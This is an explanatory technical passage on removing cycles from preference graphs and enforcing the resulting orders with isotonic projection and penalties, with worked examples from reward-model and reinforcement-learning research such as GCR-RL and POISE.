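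When a judge picks a winner in all six pairs among four answers, every outcome that contains a cycle forces the algorithm to break a tie. In 24 of the 40 cyclic outcomes, the graph has the same shape as in this example, with one good choice and one bad one. In the other 16, three answers form a symmetric cycle, and every choice is equally arbitrary.

Small groups also make errors harder to identify. In the simulation described earlier, where 85.2% of deleted arrows were errors, the share rose from 76.3% with eight answers to 91.6% with twelve. The simulation had no groups of four, the size that Liu and colleagues use to measure cycle rates. A calculation over all 64 outcomes for four answers, with a 20% chance of error on each pair, shows that only 44% of the arrows the algorithm deletes are errors if it breaks ties at random. An exact search for the fewest deletions raises this to 53%. Both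 figures are above the 20% expected from deleting arrows at random, but about half of the deleted arrows are still correct judgments.

A designer could reverse a suspect arrow instead of deleting it. Liu and colleagues argue that discarding a doubtful judgment is safer than replacing it with its opposite. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, their models trained with deletion scored 52.9% and those trained with reversal 51.0%, with a spread of about one point between runs. In the rice example, reversing the mistake would raise A's reward from 2 to 3 and lower D's from −2 to −3.

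For ordering constraints, the two options often have the same effect. After the algorithm deletes D → A, the path A → B → C → D still requires A to be worth at least as much as D. Whenever restoring a deleted arrow would create a cycle, the remaining arrows already rank that pair in the opposite order.

### Adding arrows by falling weight

Zhang and colleagues' method, GCR-RL (Geometric Coherence Regularized Reinforcement Learning), builds the graph by adding arrows instead of removing them. It sorts the candidate arrows by weight and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would close a loop. Suppose the six comparisons from the rice example have the following confidence weights, and the mistaken one has the highest.

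| Arrow | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D → A | 0.90 | Kept |
| A → B | 0.80 | Kept |
| B → C | 0.70 | Kept |
| A → C | 0.65 | Kept |
| B → D | 0.62 | Skipped, would close D → A → B → D |
| C → D | 0.60 | Skipped, would close D → A → C → D |

The resulting order is D, A, B, C, which puts the advice to keep rice for two weeks first. The method keeps the mistaken comparison and discards two correct ones.

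Zhang and colleagues prove that the result is maximal, meaning that adding any skipped arrow would create a cycle. It isn't the best result, though, because the kept arrows have a total weight of 3.05, while deleting only D → A would keep 3.37. The greedy rule fails because it never adds up the evidence against an arrow. B → D and C → D have a combined weight of 1.22, more than the 0.90 of the mistaken D → A, but the rule checks them separately, after it has already accepted D → A.

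Hu and colleagues use a weighted version of the Eades algorithm, which compares the total weight of each option's wins with that of its losses. Here A leads B by 0.55 to 0.52, so the algorithm takes A first and deletes only the mistaken comparison, D → A. But if the weight of D → A were 0.94 instead of 0.90, A's score would fall to 0.51 and the algorithm would take B first. It would then take D, delete A → B and C → D, and keep the mistake. Rerunning the algorithm with slightly different weights is an easy way to check whether a ranking depends on such a narrow margin.

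### Constraints from the learner's own updates

GCR-RL has no separate judge and takes its arrows from the learner's own temporal-difference updates. The confidence weight for an update is

w = σ(Δ / τ) × c

Here Δ is the target minus the state's current value, τ sets the scale, and c is e raised to the negative variance of the next state's action values. In the earlier update example, the state had value 2.0 and the target was 2.7, so Δ is 0.7. With τ = 1, the logistic function gives 0.67. If the next state has two actions with values 3.0 and 2.0, the variance is 0.25, c is 0.78 and the weight is 0.52. The method considers only pairs of states that the network represents similarly and discards candidates with low weights before it builds the graph.

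The factor c measures how similar the values of the next state's actions are, not whether those values are right. An untrained network that gives every action almost the same value therefore gets a c close to 1. If one action is worth 3 and another −3, the variance is 9 and c is about 0.0001, so a state where the choice of action matters a great deal contributes almost nothing to the order.

The larger danger is that the constraints can repeat the learner's own mistakes. Suppose state X is really worth 0.9 and a similar state Y is worth 2.3, but the learner estimates the state after X at 3.0 instead of its true value of 1.0. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, X's target is 2.7, which suggests that X should rank above Y. Enforcing that order raises X's estimated value or lowers Y's. States that lead to X then pick up its inflated value through their own targets, so later updates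 can seem to confirm the mistake. A person who compared X with Y would provide independent evidence, but the learner's estimates can't correct an error they all share.

Zhang and colleagues' guarantees about following the true order hold only if the arrows agree with that order. They call strict enforcement "brittle early in training", when the true order is still unknown, so they offer a softer version. In small test environments where the true values are known, a developer can count how many arrows point the wrong way as training proceeds.

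Building a new graph for each minibatch, a small sample of the learner's experience, creates a further problem. In the theory, each stage of the order keeps all earlier relations and may add more, but the graph-building procedure removes cycles only within the current batch. One batch might produce X → Y and Y → Z, and the next Z → X. Neither graph contains a cycle, but the two combined do, so together they push the values around a loop. Pooling the arrows from recent batches and checking the combined graph would reveal such cycles.

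Keeping one permanent graph would prevent such loops, but it would also make early mistakes permanent. If D → A, A → B and A → C were already in the graph, the greedy rule would reject B → D and C → D in every later batch, however strong the evidence for them became.

### Pairs that nobody ranked

Removing cycles leaves a partial order, but many procedures then produce a full ranking. If the only remaining comparisons are A over C and B over D, six full rankings agree with both. Hu and colleagues choose one by counting how many other answers each answer can reach by following arrows, and they break ties alphabetically. A and B each reach one answer and C and D reach none, so the ranking is A, B, C, D.

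That ranking orders six pairs, but a judge compared only two of them. Swapping the labels of A and B, and of C and D, would reverse the order within each pair without changing the evidence. If a developer used the full ranking as training data, the model would learn the four invented orderings as firmly as the two that came from a judge.

*From Incomplete Preferences to Ranking via Optimization* gives an example with two voters. One says that X2 and X3 are better than X4 and knows nothing about X1. The other says that X1 is better than X3 and knows nothing about X2 or X4. An optimisation method finds three equally good rankings, in which X2 comes first, second or third. The paper slightly favours X1 over X2 because X1 beat a stronger opponent, which is a reasonable principle but not one that either voter expressed.

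A value function gives every option a number, so it will usually rank A against B even if the constraints don't. If the pair is left unconstrained, its order comes from the learned estimates and therefore reflects the evidence behind them. Completing the ranking first overrides that evidence with an arbitrary choice.

### Methods that abstain

In *Selective Preference Aggregation*, Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun (2025) sort options into tiers and compare only options in different tiers. The designer sets a dissent parameter, which is the largest share of people any comparison may overrule and must be below one half. In their example with five people and four items, everyone prefers A and B to C and D, so a parameter of zero gives two tiers. Allowing each comparison to overrule up to one person identifies a single winner, and allowing up to two gives a full ranking.

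The algorithm draws an arrow from one item to another if so many people judge the first at least as good as the second that a ranking must not contradict them. It then merges any items that form a cycle into one tier. This takes time proportional to the number of judgments, so it avoids the NP-hard problem, and the algorithm never has to choose which arrow in a cycle to delete.

As with the method of Karnysheva and colleagues, a single mistaken arrow from D to A puts all four answers in one tier. Adding more judges can fix this. If four out of five judges give the correct order and the fifth differs only in ranking D above A, setting the dissent parameter to 0.2 overrules that verdict and recovers the order A, B, C, D.

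Kadekodi and colleagues treat items in the same tier as incomparable, not equally good, so a designer who gave them equal values would add a claim that the method deliberately avoids. The method treats missing judgments as ties, which count against any claim about the pair, so judgments collected later can't overturn a claim it has already made. This caution can discard a lot of information when data are sparse. If one judge has said only that A beats C and B beats D, the missing judgments connect all four answers, and the method drops even the two comparisons it has.

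*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm* (2023) treats votes around a loop as cancelling each other out. It removes whole loops instead of searching for the one bad vote in each, and the partial order that remains is unique and efficient to compute. In the rice example, the largest set of votes that cancel out is the loop A → B → C → D → A. Removing it leaves A over C and B over D. This preserves more of the ordering than a single tier would, but it discards three correct comparisons along with the mistaken one.

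Abstention also helps with pairs that no one has compared. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) studies options described by the features they have. Its method predicts a preference only if all the simplest models that fit the known comparisons agree on it.

They show why with an example in which someone prefers the fourth of four features to the third, the third to the second, and the second to the first. Feature values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and of 1, 3, 4, 5 both fit these comparisons. With the first set of values, an option that has the first and fourth features totals 6, and one that has the second and third totals 5. With the second set, the totals are 6 and 7. A learner that settled on either set would report a preference that came entirely from its choice of numbers, so the cautious method makes no prediction.

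Its safeguard covers gaps in the data but not contradictions. If the comparisons contain a cycle, no set of values fits them, so the designer still has to remove the cycle first. The method also predicts less when fewer comparisons are available, and Gilbert and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between reliability and predictive power.

### Repairing a person's preferences

The same problem arises for an adviser who wants to help a person with inconsistent preferences. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, proposes replacing them with the consistent preferences that differ least. If the original preferences are drawn as a graph, the best replacement is the full ranking that can be reached by adding or deleting the fewest arrows.

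In the rice example, the best repair takes two edits, deleting D → A and adding A → D. Every other ranking takes at least four. When preferences are sparse, many rankings can tie for the best repair. If the person has ranked only A over C and B over D, six rankings tie, each with four added arrows. With no preferences among four options, all 24 rankings tie. niplav found an average of about 3.4 tied repairs across possible graphs on four options, and in random samples the average rose with the number of options. The published program tries every ranking, so it quickly becomes too slow as the number of options grows.

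Finding the ranking with the fewest edits is equivalent to the earlier problem of deleting the fewest arrows, which is NP-hard. The two are equivalent because a full ranking has a fixed number of arrows (six for four options), so each deletion requires one more addition.

A reader of the proposal replied that resolving conflicts in human preferences should take into account people's meta-preferences (their views about their own preferences) instead of always choosing the simplest repair. Another comment suggested building these views into the edit penalties, for example by penalizing a deletion 1.5 times as much as an addition. If the repair must end in a full ranking, a uniform penalty like that would not change which repair is chosen, because each extra deletion requires an extra addition. It would matter if the repair could stop at a partial order, or if the penalty depended on which preference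 was at stake.

Meta-preferences are most useful when several repairs require the same minimum number of edits. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, dropping any one of the three comparisons removes the cycle. Suppose the person explains that accuracy should come first, and that they preferred C to A because of style. Then C over A is the comparison to drop, which leaves the ranking A, B, C. Another person with the same cycle might care most about style and want a different repair. Both people's comparisons form the same graph, so no algorithm given only the graph could determine which repair each person wants.

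## Moving the estimates until they obey the order

Once the preference graph has no cycles, each remaining arrow becomes a constraint on two values. Isotonic projection changes the raw values as little as possible until they satisfy every constraint. Given raw values y, it finds the values x that

minimise Σ (x_i − y_i)², subject to x_i ≥ x_j for every arrow i → j

In the rice example, the scores violate only the constraint between A, at 1.2, and B, at 1.8. The projection moves both to 1.5 and leaves C and D unchanged, for a total squared change of 0.18. Raising A to 1.9 would also fix the order, but the squared change would be 0.49.

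The problem always has exactly one solution. If two different sets of values that obey the order tied for closest to the raw scores, their average would also obey the order and would be closer than either.

A designer can also weight each squared change by how reliable the score is. If A's score carries four times the weight of B's, both scores move to 1.32 instead of 1.5.

### Pool Adjacent Violators

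For a full ranking, the Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm finds the exact solution in a single pass from the worst option to the best:

1. Add the next option as a block of its own.
2. If its value is lower than that of the block before it, merge the two and give every option in the merged block their average.
3. Compare the merged block with the one before it, and keep merging until the blocks are in order.

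Suppose five options, from worst to best, have raw values of 1, 4, 3, 1 and 5.

| Value added | Values so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1, 3.5, 3.5 |
| 1 | 1, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67 |
| 5 | 1, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67, 5 |

The algorithm averages because it minimises squared distance. If two neighbours are in the wrong order, the closest values that obey the constraint must be equal, since any gap between them would move both further from their raw values than necessary. The mean of several numbers is the single value with the smallest total squared distance to them.

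Each merge removes a block, so n options need at most n − 1 merges, and the running time is proportional to n. Yang and Barber (2017), in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*, note that the same projection works for pass-or-fail data. If four robot policies, ranked from worst to best, each try a task once and respectively fail, pass, fail and pass, the most likely success rates that follow the ranking are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

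### Orders that leave some pairs unranked

A single pass is not enough for a general partial order, because the order may leave some pairs of options unranked. Suppose A and B both rank above C, but nobody has compared A with B. With raw values of 1 for A, 4 for B and 6 for C, the projection moves A and C to 3.5 and leaves B at 4. If B's raw value were 2, C would still exceed it at 3.5, so the projection would move all three to 3. Whether B has to move therefore depends on where A and C end up.

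Kyng, Rao and Sachdeva (2015), in *Fast, Provable Algorithms for Isotonic Regression in all ℓp-norms*, solve the general case with convex optimisation. The best earlier exact method took time proportional to n²m + n³ log n for n options and m arrows. Ignoring constants, that is nearly 20 billion steps for 1,000 options and 10,000 arrows. Their method finds an approximate solution in time that grows roughly as m^1.5. On grid-shaped orders, their program took 11 seconds for 5,000 options and 156 seconds for 80,000.

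*Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (2022) gives an approximate method whose running time is almost proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. The method needs only those arrows, not every pair they imply. A chain of 1,000 options, for example, has 999 arrows but implies an order for 499,500 pairs. Running time matters for a learner that orders thousands of states at once, but not for a developer with a few answers per prompt.

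Orders made of tiers require much less computation. Gunasekar, Koyejo and Ghosh (2016), in *Preference Completion from Partial Rankings*, show that a designer can sort the options within each tier by raw value and then run Pool Adjacent Violators on the whole list. The result is exact, and sorting accounts for most of the running time. This approach suits the tiers that Kadekodi and colleagues' method produces.

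### POISE: editing a robot reward model's scores

In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang and colleagues use isotonic projection to clean training data for robot reward models. Their algorithm, Preference-Ordered Isotonic Score Editing (POISE), treats the comparisons as correct and edits the scores, which are whole numbers from 1 to 5. For each group of videos or answers, it builds a full order from the comparisons, runs Pool Adjacent Violators and rounds the results to whole numbers, with halves rounded up.

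Their example has four items with scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5 when listed from worst to best according to the comparisons.

| Item | Raw score | After projection | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second worst | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Second best | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Best | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle two scores are in the opposite order to the comparison between them, so the projection sets both to 2.5. Rounding then takes both to 3, so only one score differs from its original value. Rounding can't create a new reversal because it never puts a lower number above a higher one.

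POISE rewrote 5,945 of the 90,144 scores in the training data, or about 7%, and removed every reversal. Denoising the scores alone doesn't remove the reversals, because it doesn't use the comparisons. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores in the same data with the averaging method from *TrustJudge*, 20.46% of pairs were still reversals, about as many as before.

The groups in this dataset had at most three items, and fewer than 1% contained a cycle, so experts could relabel those groups by hand. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups would have more cycles and that POISE has no automatic way to remove them.

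POISE also projects onto a full order even when the comparisons leave some pairs unranked. Suppose A and B both beat C, nobody has compared A with B, and their raw scores are 4, 2 and 1. These scores already satisfy both comparisons. But if the algorithm places B above A in its full order, it pools A and B at 3. Sorting unranked items by their raw scores, as in the method for tiers, avoids this.

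### Why projection helps when the order is right

Call the raw scores y, the projected scores p and the true scores g, and suppose that the true scores obey the order. Every point on the straight line from p to g also obeys it, because an average of two ordered lists is ordered. Since p is the closest ordered list to y, a small step from p towards g can't bring it closer to y. This means that

(y − p) · (g − p) ≤ 0

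Expanding the squared distance between the raw and true scores gives

‖y − g‖² = ‖y − p‖² + ‖p − g‖² − 2(y − p) · (g − p)

The last term, with its minus sign, is zero or positive. Dropping it and rearranging gives

‖p − g‖² ≤ ‖y − g‖² − ‖y − p‖²

The total squared error therefore falls by at least the squared size of the edit. In the example from Wang and colleagues, suppose the true scores are 1, 2, 3 and 5. The two middle raw scores are each off by 1, so the total squared error is 2. After projection, they are each off by 0.5, so the total squared error is 0.5. The squared size of the edit is also 0.5, so the theorem guarantees a fall of at least 0.5, and the actual fall is 1.5.

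The guarantee covers the total squared error, so an individual score can still get worse. If two items have true scores of 2 and 3 and raw scores of 2 and 1, pooling moves both to 1.5. The total squared error falls from 4 to 2.5, but the first score, which was correct, is now off by 0.5.

Yang and Barber prove that, for a full ranking, the largest error can't grow either. In this example it falls from 2 to 1.5. They also show that projection never increases the largest difference between two sets of scores. If two runs of a reward model give scores that differ by at most 0.2 on every option, the projected scores also differ by at most 0.2.

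Rounding the projected scores can break the guarantee. Suppose two items have true scores of 1 and 2 and raw scores of 3 and 2. The raw scores have a squared error of 4. Projecting both to 2.5 reduces the error to 2.5, but rounding both up to 3 raises it to 5. Rounding does not always break the guarantee. With true scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5, the rounded scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 have a squared error of 1, still below the original 2.

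Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the unrounded scores. They suggest that searching directly for the closest ordered whole numbers would restore it, but the guarantee can still fail in this example, because the pairs 3, 3 and 2, 2 are equally close to the raw scores and choosing the first still gives an error of 5. Training on the fractional scores avoids the problem.

### What a wrong constraint costs

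The proof fails if the true scores don't obey the order. If the true scores in the four-item example are 1, 3, 2 and 5, then the model scored every item correctly and the comparison between the middle two was wrong. Projection then raises the error from 0 to 0.5.

The error added by a wrong comparison grows with the square of the gap between the scores. If two accurate scores differ by d, the wrong comparison moves each by d/2 and adds d²/2 to the total squared error. For example, if the true scores are 5 and 1, both become 3 and the error rises by 8, which is 16 times the increase in the previous example.

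In a longer order, a wrong comparison can distort the scores of options it didn't involve. The greedy method in the last section kept a mistaken comparison and ranked the rice answers D, A, B, C. Projecting the raw scores onto this order pools A, B and D at 0.87 and leaves C at 0.5. The advice to keep rice for two weeks then scores the same as the two safe answers and higher than the advice to smell the rice first.

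Yang and Barber show that if the true values in a full ranking break the order by at most ε, projecting them moves none by more than ε. Combined with their other result, this means the largest error after projection is at most the largest raw error plus ε. A judge that confuses only options of nearly equal quality can therefore add little to the largest error.

A wrong comparison can even improve the scores if the model's scores were too far apart. Pooling a single pair replaces both scores with their average, which reduces the squared error whenever the true gap is less than half the raw one. Suppose the model scores two videos 4 and 2, their true scores are 3.2 and 2.8, and the judge wrongly prefers the second. Pooling both at 3 cuts the total squared error from 1.28 to 0.08.

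If the assumed order is wrong, more data won't correct the estimates. *Iterative Isotonic Regression* (2013) shows that they approach the closest values that follow that order. For example, if the order wrongly places an item with a true value of 1 above an item with a true value of 5, both estimates would end up at 3 even with unlimited ratings.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the comparisons are systematically biased, POISE keeps the biased order and can pass the error on to the scores. They also note that comparisons may not be more reliable than scores for every robot task.

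A developer can look for such errors by listing the largest edits and asking people to check them. An edit lowers the squared error by at least the square of its size if the order is right, and raises it by exactly that amount if the raw scores were right. Human checks are therefore most useful for the largest edits, although an edit's size does not show whether the order or the raw scores are wrong.

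### How pooling hides failure

Projection replaces reversals with ties, so it can erase the ranking it was meant to enforce. If four options, listed from worst to best, have scores of 5, 4, 2 and 1, the projection gives all four a score of 3.

A constant function satisfies every ordering constraint that has no margin. Giving all 90,144 items in the POISE dataset a score of 3 would reduce reversals from 20.15% to 0%, as POISE does, but would discard all the information in the scores. POISE avoids this by changing the scores as little as possible. Its reversal rate is still 0% by construction, so that figure alone doesn't show that the scores improved.

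The definition of a reversal contributes to the problem because it ignores ties. In the four-item example, one of the six pairs is a reversal before the edit and none is afterwards. Under the broader definition of a conflict in *TrustJudge*, there would be one conflict both before and after the edit.

Developers can easily monitor ties by counting the pairs where the judge picked a winner but the edited scores are equal, and by comparing the number of distinct values and their spread before and after the edit. If the reversal rate falls while the tie rate rises, the method is merging options instead of ranking them. Ties also matter in training, because equal scores don't train a policy to choose the better of two answers.

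### Margins

A margin prevents ties by requiring the better option to score higher by at least some amount ε. To enforce it for a full ranking, the method numbers the options 0, 1, 2 and so on from worst to best, subtracts ε times each option's number from its raw value, runs the ordinary Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm, and adds the same amounts back.

With a margin of 0.5, subtracting 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 from the scores 1, 3, 2 and 5 gives 1, 2.5, 1 and 3.5. The algorithm pools the middle two at 1.75. Adding the subtracted amounts back gives 1, 2.25, 2.75 and 5, so the middle two differ by exactly the margin.

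The shift works because two neighbours differ by at least ε exactly when their shifted values are in order. It moves an option's raw and adjusted values by the same amount, so the distance between them doesn't change. If annotators grade their judgments, the designer can set a larger margin for "significantly better" than for "slightly better" and subtract the running total of the margins instead.

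The table shows how the size of the margin affects the adjusted scores, and what their error would be if the true scores were 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| Margin | Adjusted scores | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2.25, 2.75, 5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25, 1.75, 3.75, 5.75 | 2.75 |

A margin of 1 recovers the true scores because they also differ by at least 1. With a margin of 2, the true scores violate the constraints, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the error is larger than the raw scores' error of 2. Two of the adjusted scores also fall outside the 1–5 scale. A full ranking of six options on that scale allows a margin of at most 0.8.

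Gunasekar and colleagues state that a similar shift works for any partial order, with each option numbered by the length of the longest chain between it and the end of the order. This fails when two routes between the same options differ in length. Suppose T beats R, R beats Q and Q beats P, while T also beats S and S beats P. The route from T to P through R and Q has three steps and the route through S has two, so no numbering can make every step equal to one.

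If S counts as one step above P, the step from S to T counts as two, and the method requires double the margin there. The scores P = 0, Q = 1, R = 2, S = 2 and T = 3 already satisfy every margin of 1, but the shifted projection would still lower S to 1.5 and raise T to 3.5. Numbering S from the top instead moves the doubled margin to the step between P and S. A general optimisation program avoids the error because it can handle the margins directly.

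Gunasekar and colleagues need margins for a different reason. They predict how each person would rank items such as films, using only the order of the ratings, so the estimates aren't tied to the raw scores. Without a margin, giving every film a value of zero would satisfy all the constraints without penalty. The margin here only sets the scale of the estimates, because doubling it and adjusting the other setting to match doubles every estimate and leaves the rankings unchanged.

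They tested the method on ratings from 923 users of a film website. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with held-out ratings, compared with 0.37 for a standard method that fits the numbers themselves.

### How much an order can correct

Projecting onto a correct order removes only part of the noise, and how much it removes depends on how many pairs the order ranks. For a full ranking, the best case is when all n options have equal true values. *Compressed sensing and optimal denoising of monotone signals* (2017) states that in this case, if the noise is independent and normal with the same variance σ² for every option, projection reduces the expected total squared error from nσ² to (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)σ².

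The error falls from 2 to 1.5 times the variance for two options, from 3 to 1.83 times for three, and from 10 to 2.93 times for ten. The groups in the POISE dataset have at most three items, so under this noise model projection could remove at most 39% of the expected error. It removes less when the true values are far apart, because noise then rarely reverses the order of the estimates.

Longer rankings allow more averaging. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2017) compares a full ranking with orders based on several criteria, where one option ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion. With a full ranking of n options and one noisy score each, the average squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−2/3). With d ≥ 2 criteria, the worst-case rate slows to n^(−1/d).

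| Order | Random pairs ranked | Error rate | Options needed to cut the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 100% | n^(−2/3) | 32 times as many |
| Two criteria | 50% | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| Three criteria | 25% | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times |
| Five criteria | 6% | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |

The second column assumes that the criteria vary independently, and the last omits constants and logarithmic factors. The rates also assume that the order is correct and that the noise is independent across scores, so they don't apply to a bias that all the scores share.

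Han and colleagues explain the different rates by comparing the longest chain in the order with the largest set of mutually unranked options. A full ranking of 1,000 options has a chain of 1,000 and no unranked pairs. In a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of three criteria, the longest chain has 28 options and the largest unranked set has 75. No constraint directly links two options in that set, so the estimate for one helps to correct the estimate for the other only through options ranked against both. *Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2019) also links the speed of learning to the size of this set, as Zhang and colleagues do for value functions.

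Very sparse constraints can remove only a limited share of the error. If a developer has scores for 1,000 answers but compares them only in 500 separate pairs, enforcing the order within each pair reduces that pair's expected error from 2 to 1.5 times the variance at best, so at least 75% of the total error remains. Collecting another million separate pairs would not lower that percentage, but adding comparisons that link the pairs into longer chains would.

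The error falls faster when the true values have only a few distinct levels, because the projection can average many scores from the same level. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) shows this for full rankings and argues that no other method could do much better. For two criteria, *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (2017) reports that the error falls almost as fast as 1/n, the rate for a simple average, if all the true values are equal.

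This advantage shrinks with more criteria. Han and colleagues prove that with three criteria, the error falls no faster than n^(−2/3), even if every option has the same true value. In that case, order constraints perform much worse than averaging all the scores, but a designer could use the average only if they already knew the values were equal.

### Building values from comparisons alone

Sometimes there are no raw estimates to adjust. Stuart Armstrong considered this case in *Toy model piece #1* (2019), part of a project to turn a person's partial preferences into a utility function, which assigns each possible world a number for how good it is. A partial preference might be that a world with more people smiling is better, other things being equal.

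For a simple chain, Armstrong spaces the values evenly around zero. A chain of four worlds gets −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a chain of three gets −2, 0 and 2. A world that doesn't appear in the preference gets zero. If the preferences contain a cycle, all the worlds in it share one value, as in Karnysheva and colleagues' method.

For other partial orders, the construction minimises the sum of the squared gaps between directly linked worlds while keeping them in order. In the earlier example with two routes from T to P, this puts S halfway between T and P, and Q and R at one third and two thirds of the distance. Minimising the gaps alone would give every world the same value, so Armstrong also fixes the overall scale, which keeps the values apart as a margin would.

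A commenter suggested dividing each squared gap by the strength of the preference. In a chain of three worlds where the second preference is three times as strong as the first, the second gap would then be three times as large as the first.

Another objection was that the values depend on how finely someone divides up the worlds. Suppose one chain ranks four worlds and a separate chain ranks three, so their best worlds get values of 3 and 2. Adding two copies of a world to the shorter chain, each differing by the position of a single atom, raises its top value to 4. Its best world now ranks above the other chain's, although nobody has learned anything new about either world.

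Armstrong replied that the preferences among the copies belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. The commenter answered that this only postpones the problem until someone has to combine the two.

Separate chains also have no common zero point. One preference might rank worlds where everyone has food, water and shelter, and another might rank worlds of extreme poverty. The construction centres both chains on zero, so the good worlds and the bad ones have the same average value. Armstrong solves this by adding a third preference that ranks the worlds of extreme poverty lower. He has since marked this version of the model as obsolete.

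We could use whatever evidence the raw estimates contain to place the two chains relative to each other. Without raw estimates, the relative values of worlds in different chains depend only on the number of worlds in each chain and the choice of zero.

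## Choosing how strictly to enforce the order

Isotonic projection satisfies every constraint exactly, including the wrong ones. A designer can instead let some violations remain, which keeps the values closer to the raw estimates. The right balance depends on how reliable the order is and on whether the designer enforces it in the training labels, the training loss or each update.

### Labels, losses and updates

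POISE edits labels to obey the order, and people can inspect the edited labels before training. But a model only approximates its labels, so its scores can still reverse the order of a pair from the training data.

A penalty adds a term to the training loss for each violated constraint. Training balances these terms against the model's other errors, so some violations usually remain even on the training data.

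A hard constraint corrects the values at each update until they match the order. It covers only the states in the current batch, and correcting them can change the values of other states. Suppose the true order from best to worst is X, Y, Z, and a network gives them values of 1, 3 and 2. Only X and Y are in the batch, and the correction sets both to 2. If the network computes Z's value as X's value plus 1, Z rises to 3 and now ranks above Y, an error that wasn't there before the correction.

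None of the three ensures that the order holds on unseen inputs. The model may learn a pattern that carries over to similar inputs, but only a test on new comparisons can show this. Ensuring the order for every input requires an order that follows from the input and a network designed to preserve it. Zhang and colleagues cite QMIX, a method for teams of agents in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. They note that such designs typically need a known ordering.

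### Squared and linear penalties

Suppose two options have raw values of 1 and 3, but the first should be worth at least as much as the second. We adjust the values to minimize their squared changes plus a penalty on the violation, which is the amount by which the second value still exceeds the first. The problem is symmetric, so both values move the same distance t towards each other, and the violation is 2 − 2t.

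With a squared penalty of weight m, the cost is

2t² + m(2 − 2t)²

The minimum is at t = 2m / (1 + 2m), which leaves a violation of 2 / (1 + 2m). With a linear penalty of weight k, the cost is

2t² + k(2 − 2t)

The minimum is at t = k/2, which leaves a violation of 2 − k until it reaches zero at k = 2.

| Weight | Values, squared penalty | Violation | Values, linear penalty | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
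| 0.5 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1 | 1.25, 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.67, 2.33 | 0.67 | 1.5, 2.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.8, 2.2 | 0.4 | 2, 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.95, 2.05 | 0.095 | 2, 2 | 0 |

The squared penalty never removes the violation completely, because its gradient shrinks with the violation. The linear penalty's gradient stays constant as the violation shrinks, so a finite weight is enough to reach the exact projection.

The two penalties also affect large and small reversals differently. If the raw values are d apart in the wrong order, the squared penalty reduces the gap to d / (1 + 2m), the same proportion for every pair. The linear penalty subtracts k from the gap, so it removes small reversals completely but leaves most of a large one.

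This limits the harm from a wrong comparison between options that are far apart. In the earlier example, a judge wrongly reversed two accurate scores of 5 and 1, and exact projection added 8 to the squared error. A squared penalty with m = 1 would add 3.56, and a linear penalty with k = 1 would add 0.5. But a linear penalty also leaves most of a large reversal in place when the comparison is right.

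### Nearly-isotonic regression

Ryan Tibshirani, Holger Hoefling and Robert Tibshirani introduced the linear version in 2011 as nearly-isotonic regression. For a full ranking from worst to best, it minimises

½ Σ (y_i − x_i)² + λ Σ max(x_i − x_(i+1), 0)

The formula halves the squared change, so λ is half of k, and the violation in the two-value example disappears at λ = 1. Fu and Narasimhan apply the formula to annual global temperatures in *Near Isotonic and Near Convex Regression*.

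The solutions for all weights form a path. The table shows this path for the five options from the Pool Adjacent Violators example, whose raw values are 1, 4, 3, 1 and 5.

| k | Values from worst to best | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 3, 1, 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 3.5, 3, 1.5, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 3, 2, 5 | 1 |
| 3.33 | 1, 2.67, 2.67, 2.67, 5 | 0 |

As k increases, the 4 initially falls and the second 1 rises, while the 3 stays fixed because its two violations pull it in opposite directions. The falling value reaches 3 at k = 2, and the two then move together. They meet the rising value at k = 3.33, where the solution equals the isotonic projection and stops changing.

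Between these meeting points, every value changes linearly. *Piecewise monotone estimation in one-parameter exponential family* (2021) describes a modified Pool Adjacent Violators algorithm that computes only the meeting points and fills in the rest by interpolation. The paper also gives an example in which the true values rise, drop once and rise again. Nearly-isotonic regression keeps the drop, which isotonic regression flattens.

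Hoefling's program neariso reports the number of distinct values in each solution as its degrees of freedom. In this example, the number is four at k = 2 and three at k = 3.33. A developer can use it to see how much of the ranking has turned into ties.

*Estimating Piecewise Monotone Signals* (2019) notes that the 2011 path algorithm does not apply to orders that leave some pairs unranked. Another algorithm gives the exact solution on any weighted graph, but for only one penalty weight at a time.

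Chatterjee and Ghoshal (2026), in *Pointwise Minmax Representations for Total Variation Denoising on Graphs*, prove that a finite weight λ still gives the exact projection if it exceeds the number of options times the range of the raw values. For the five options, this bound is λ = 20, or k = 40, although k = 3.33 is enough. They do not claim that their bound is the smallest possible.

*A generalized lasso formulation of weighted and regularized (nearly-)isotonic regression on graphs* (Pastukhov, 2026) extends this result to problems where some options have no raw value. It adds a small penalty on the squared gaps between linked options, which fills in the missing values. For example, an unscored option between neighbours worth 1 and 3 gets a value of 2.

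### GCR-RL as a penalty

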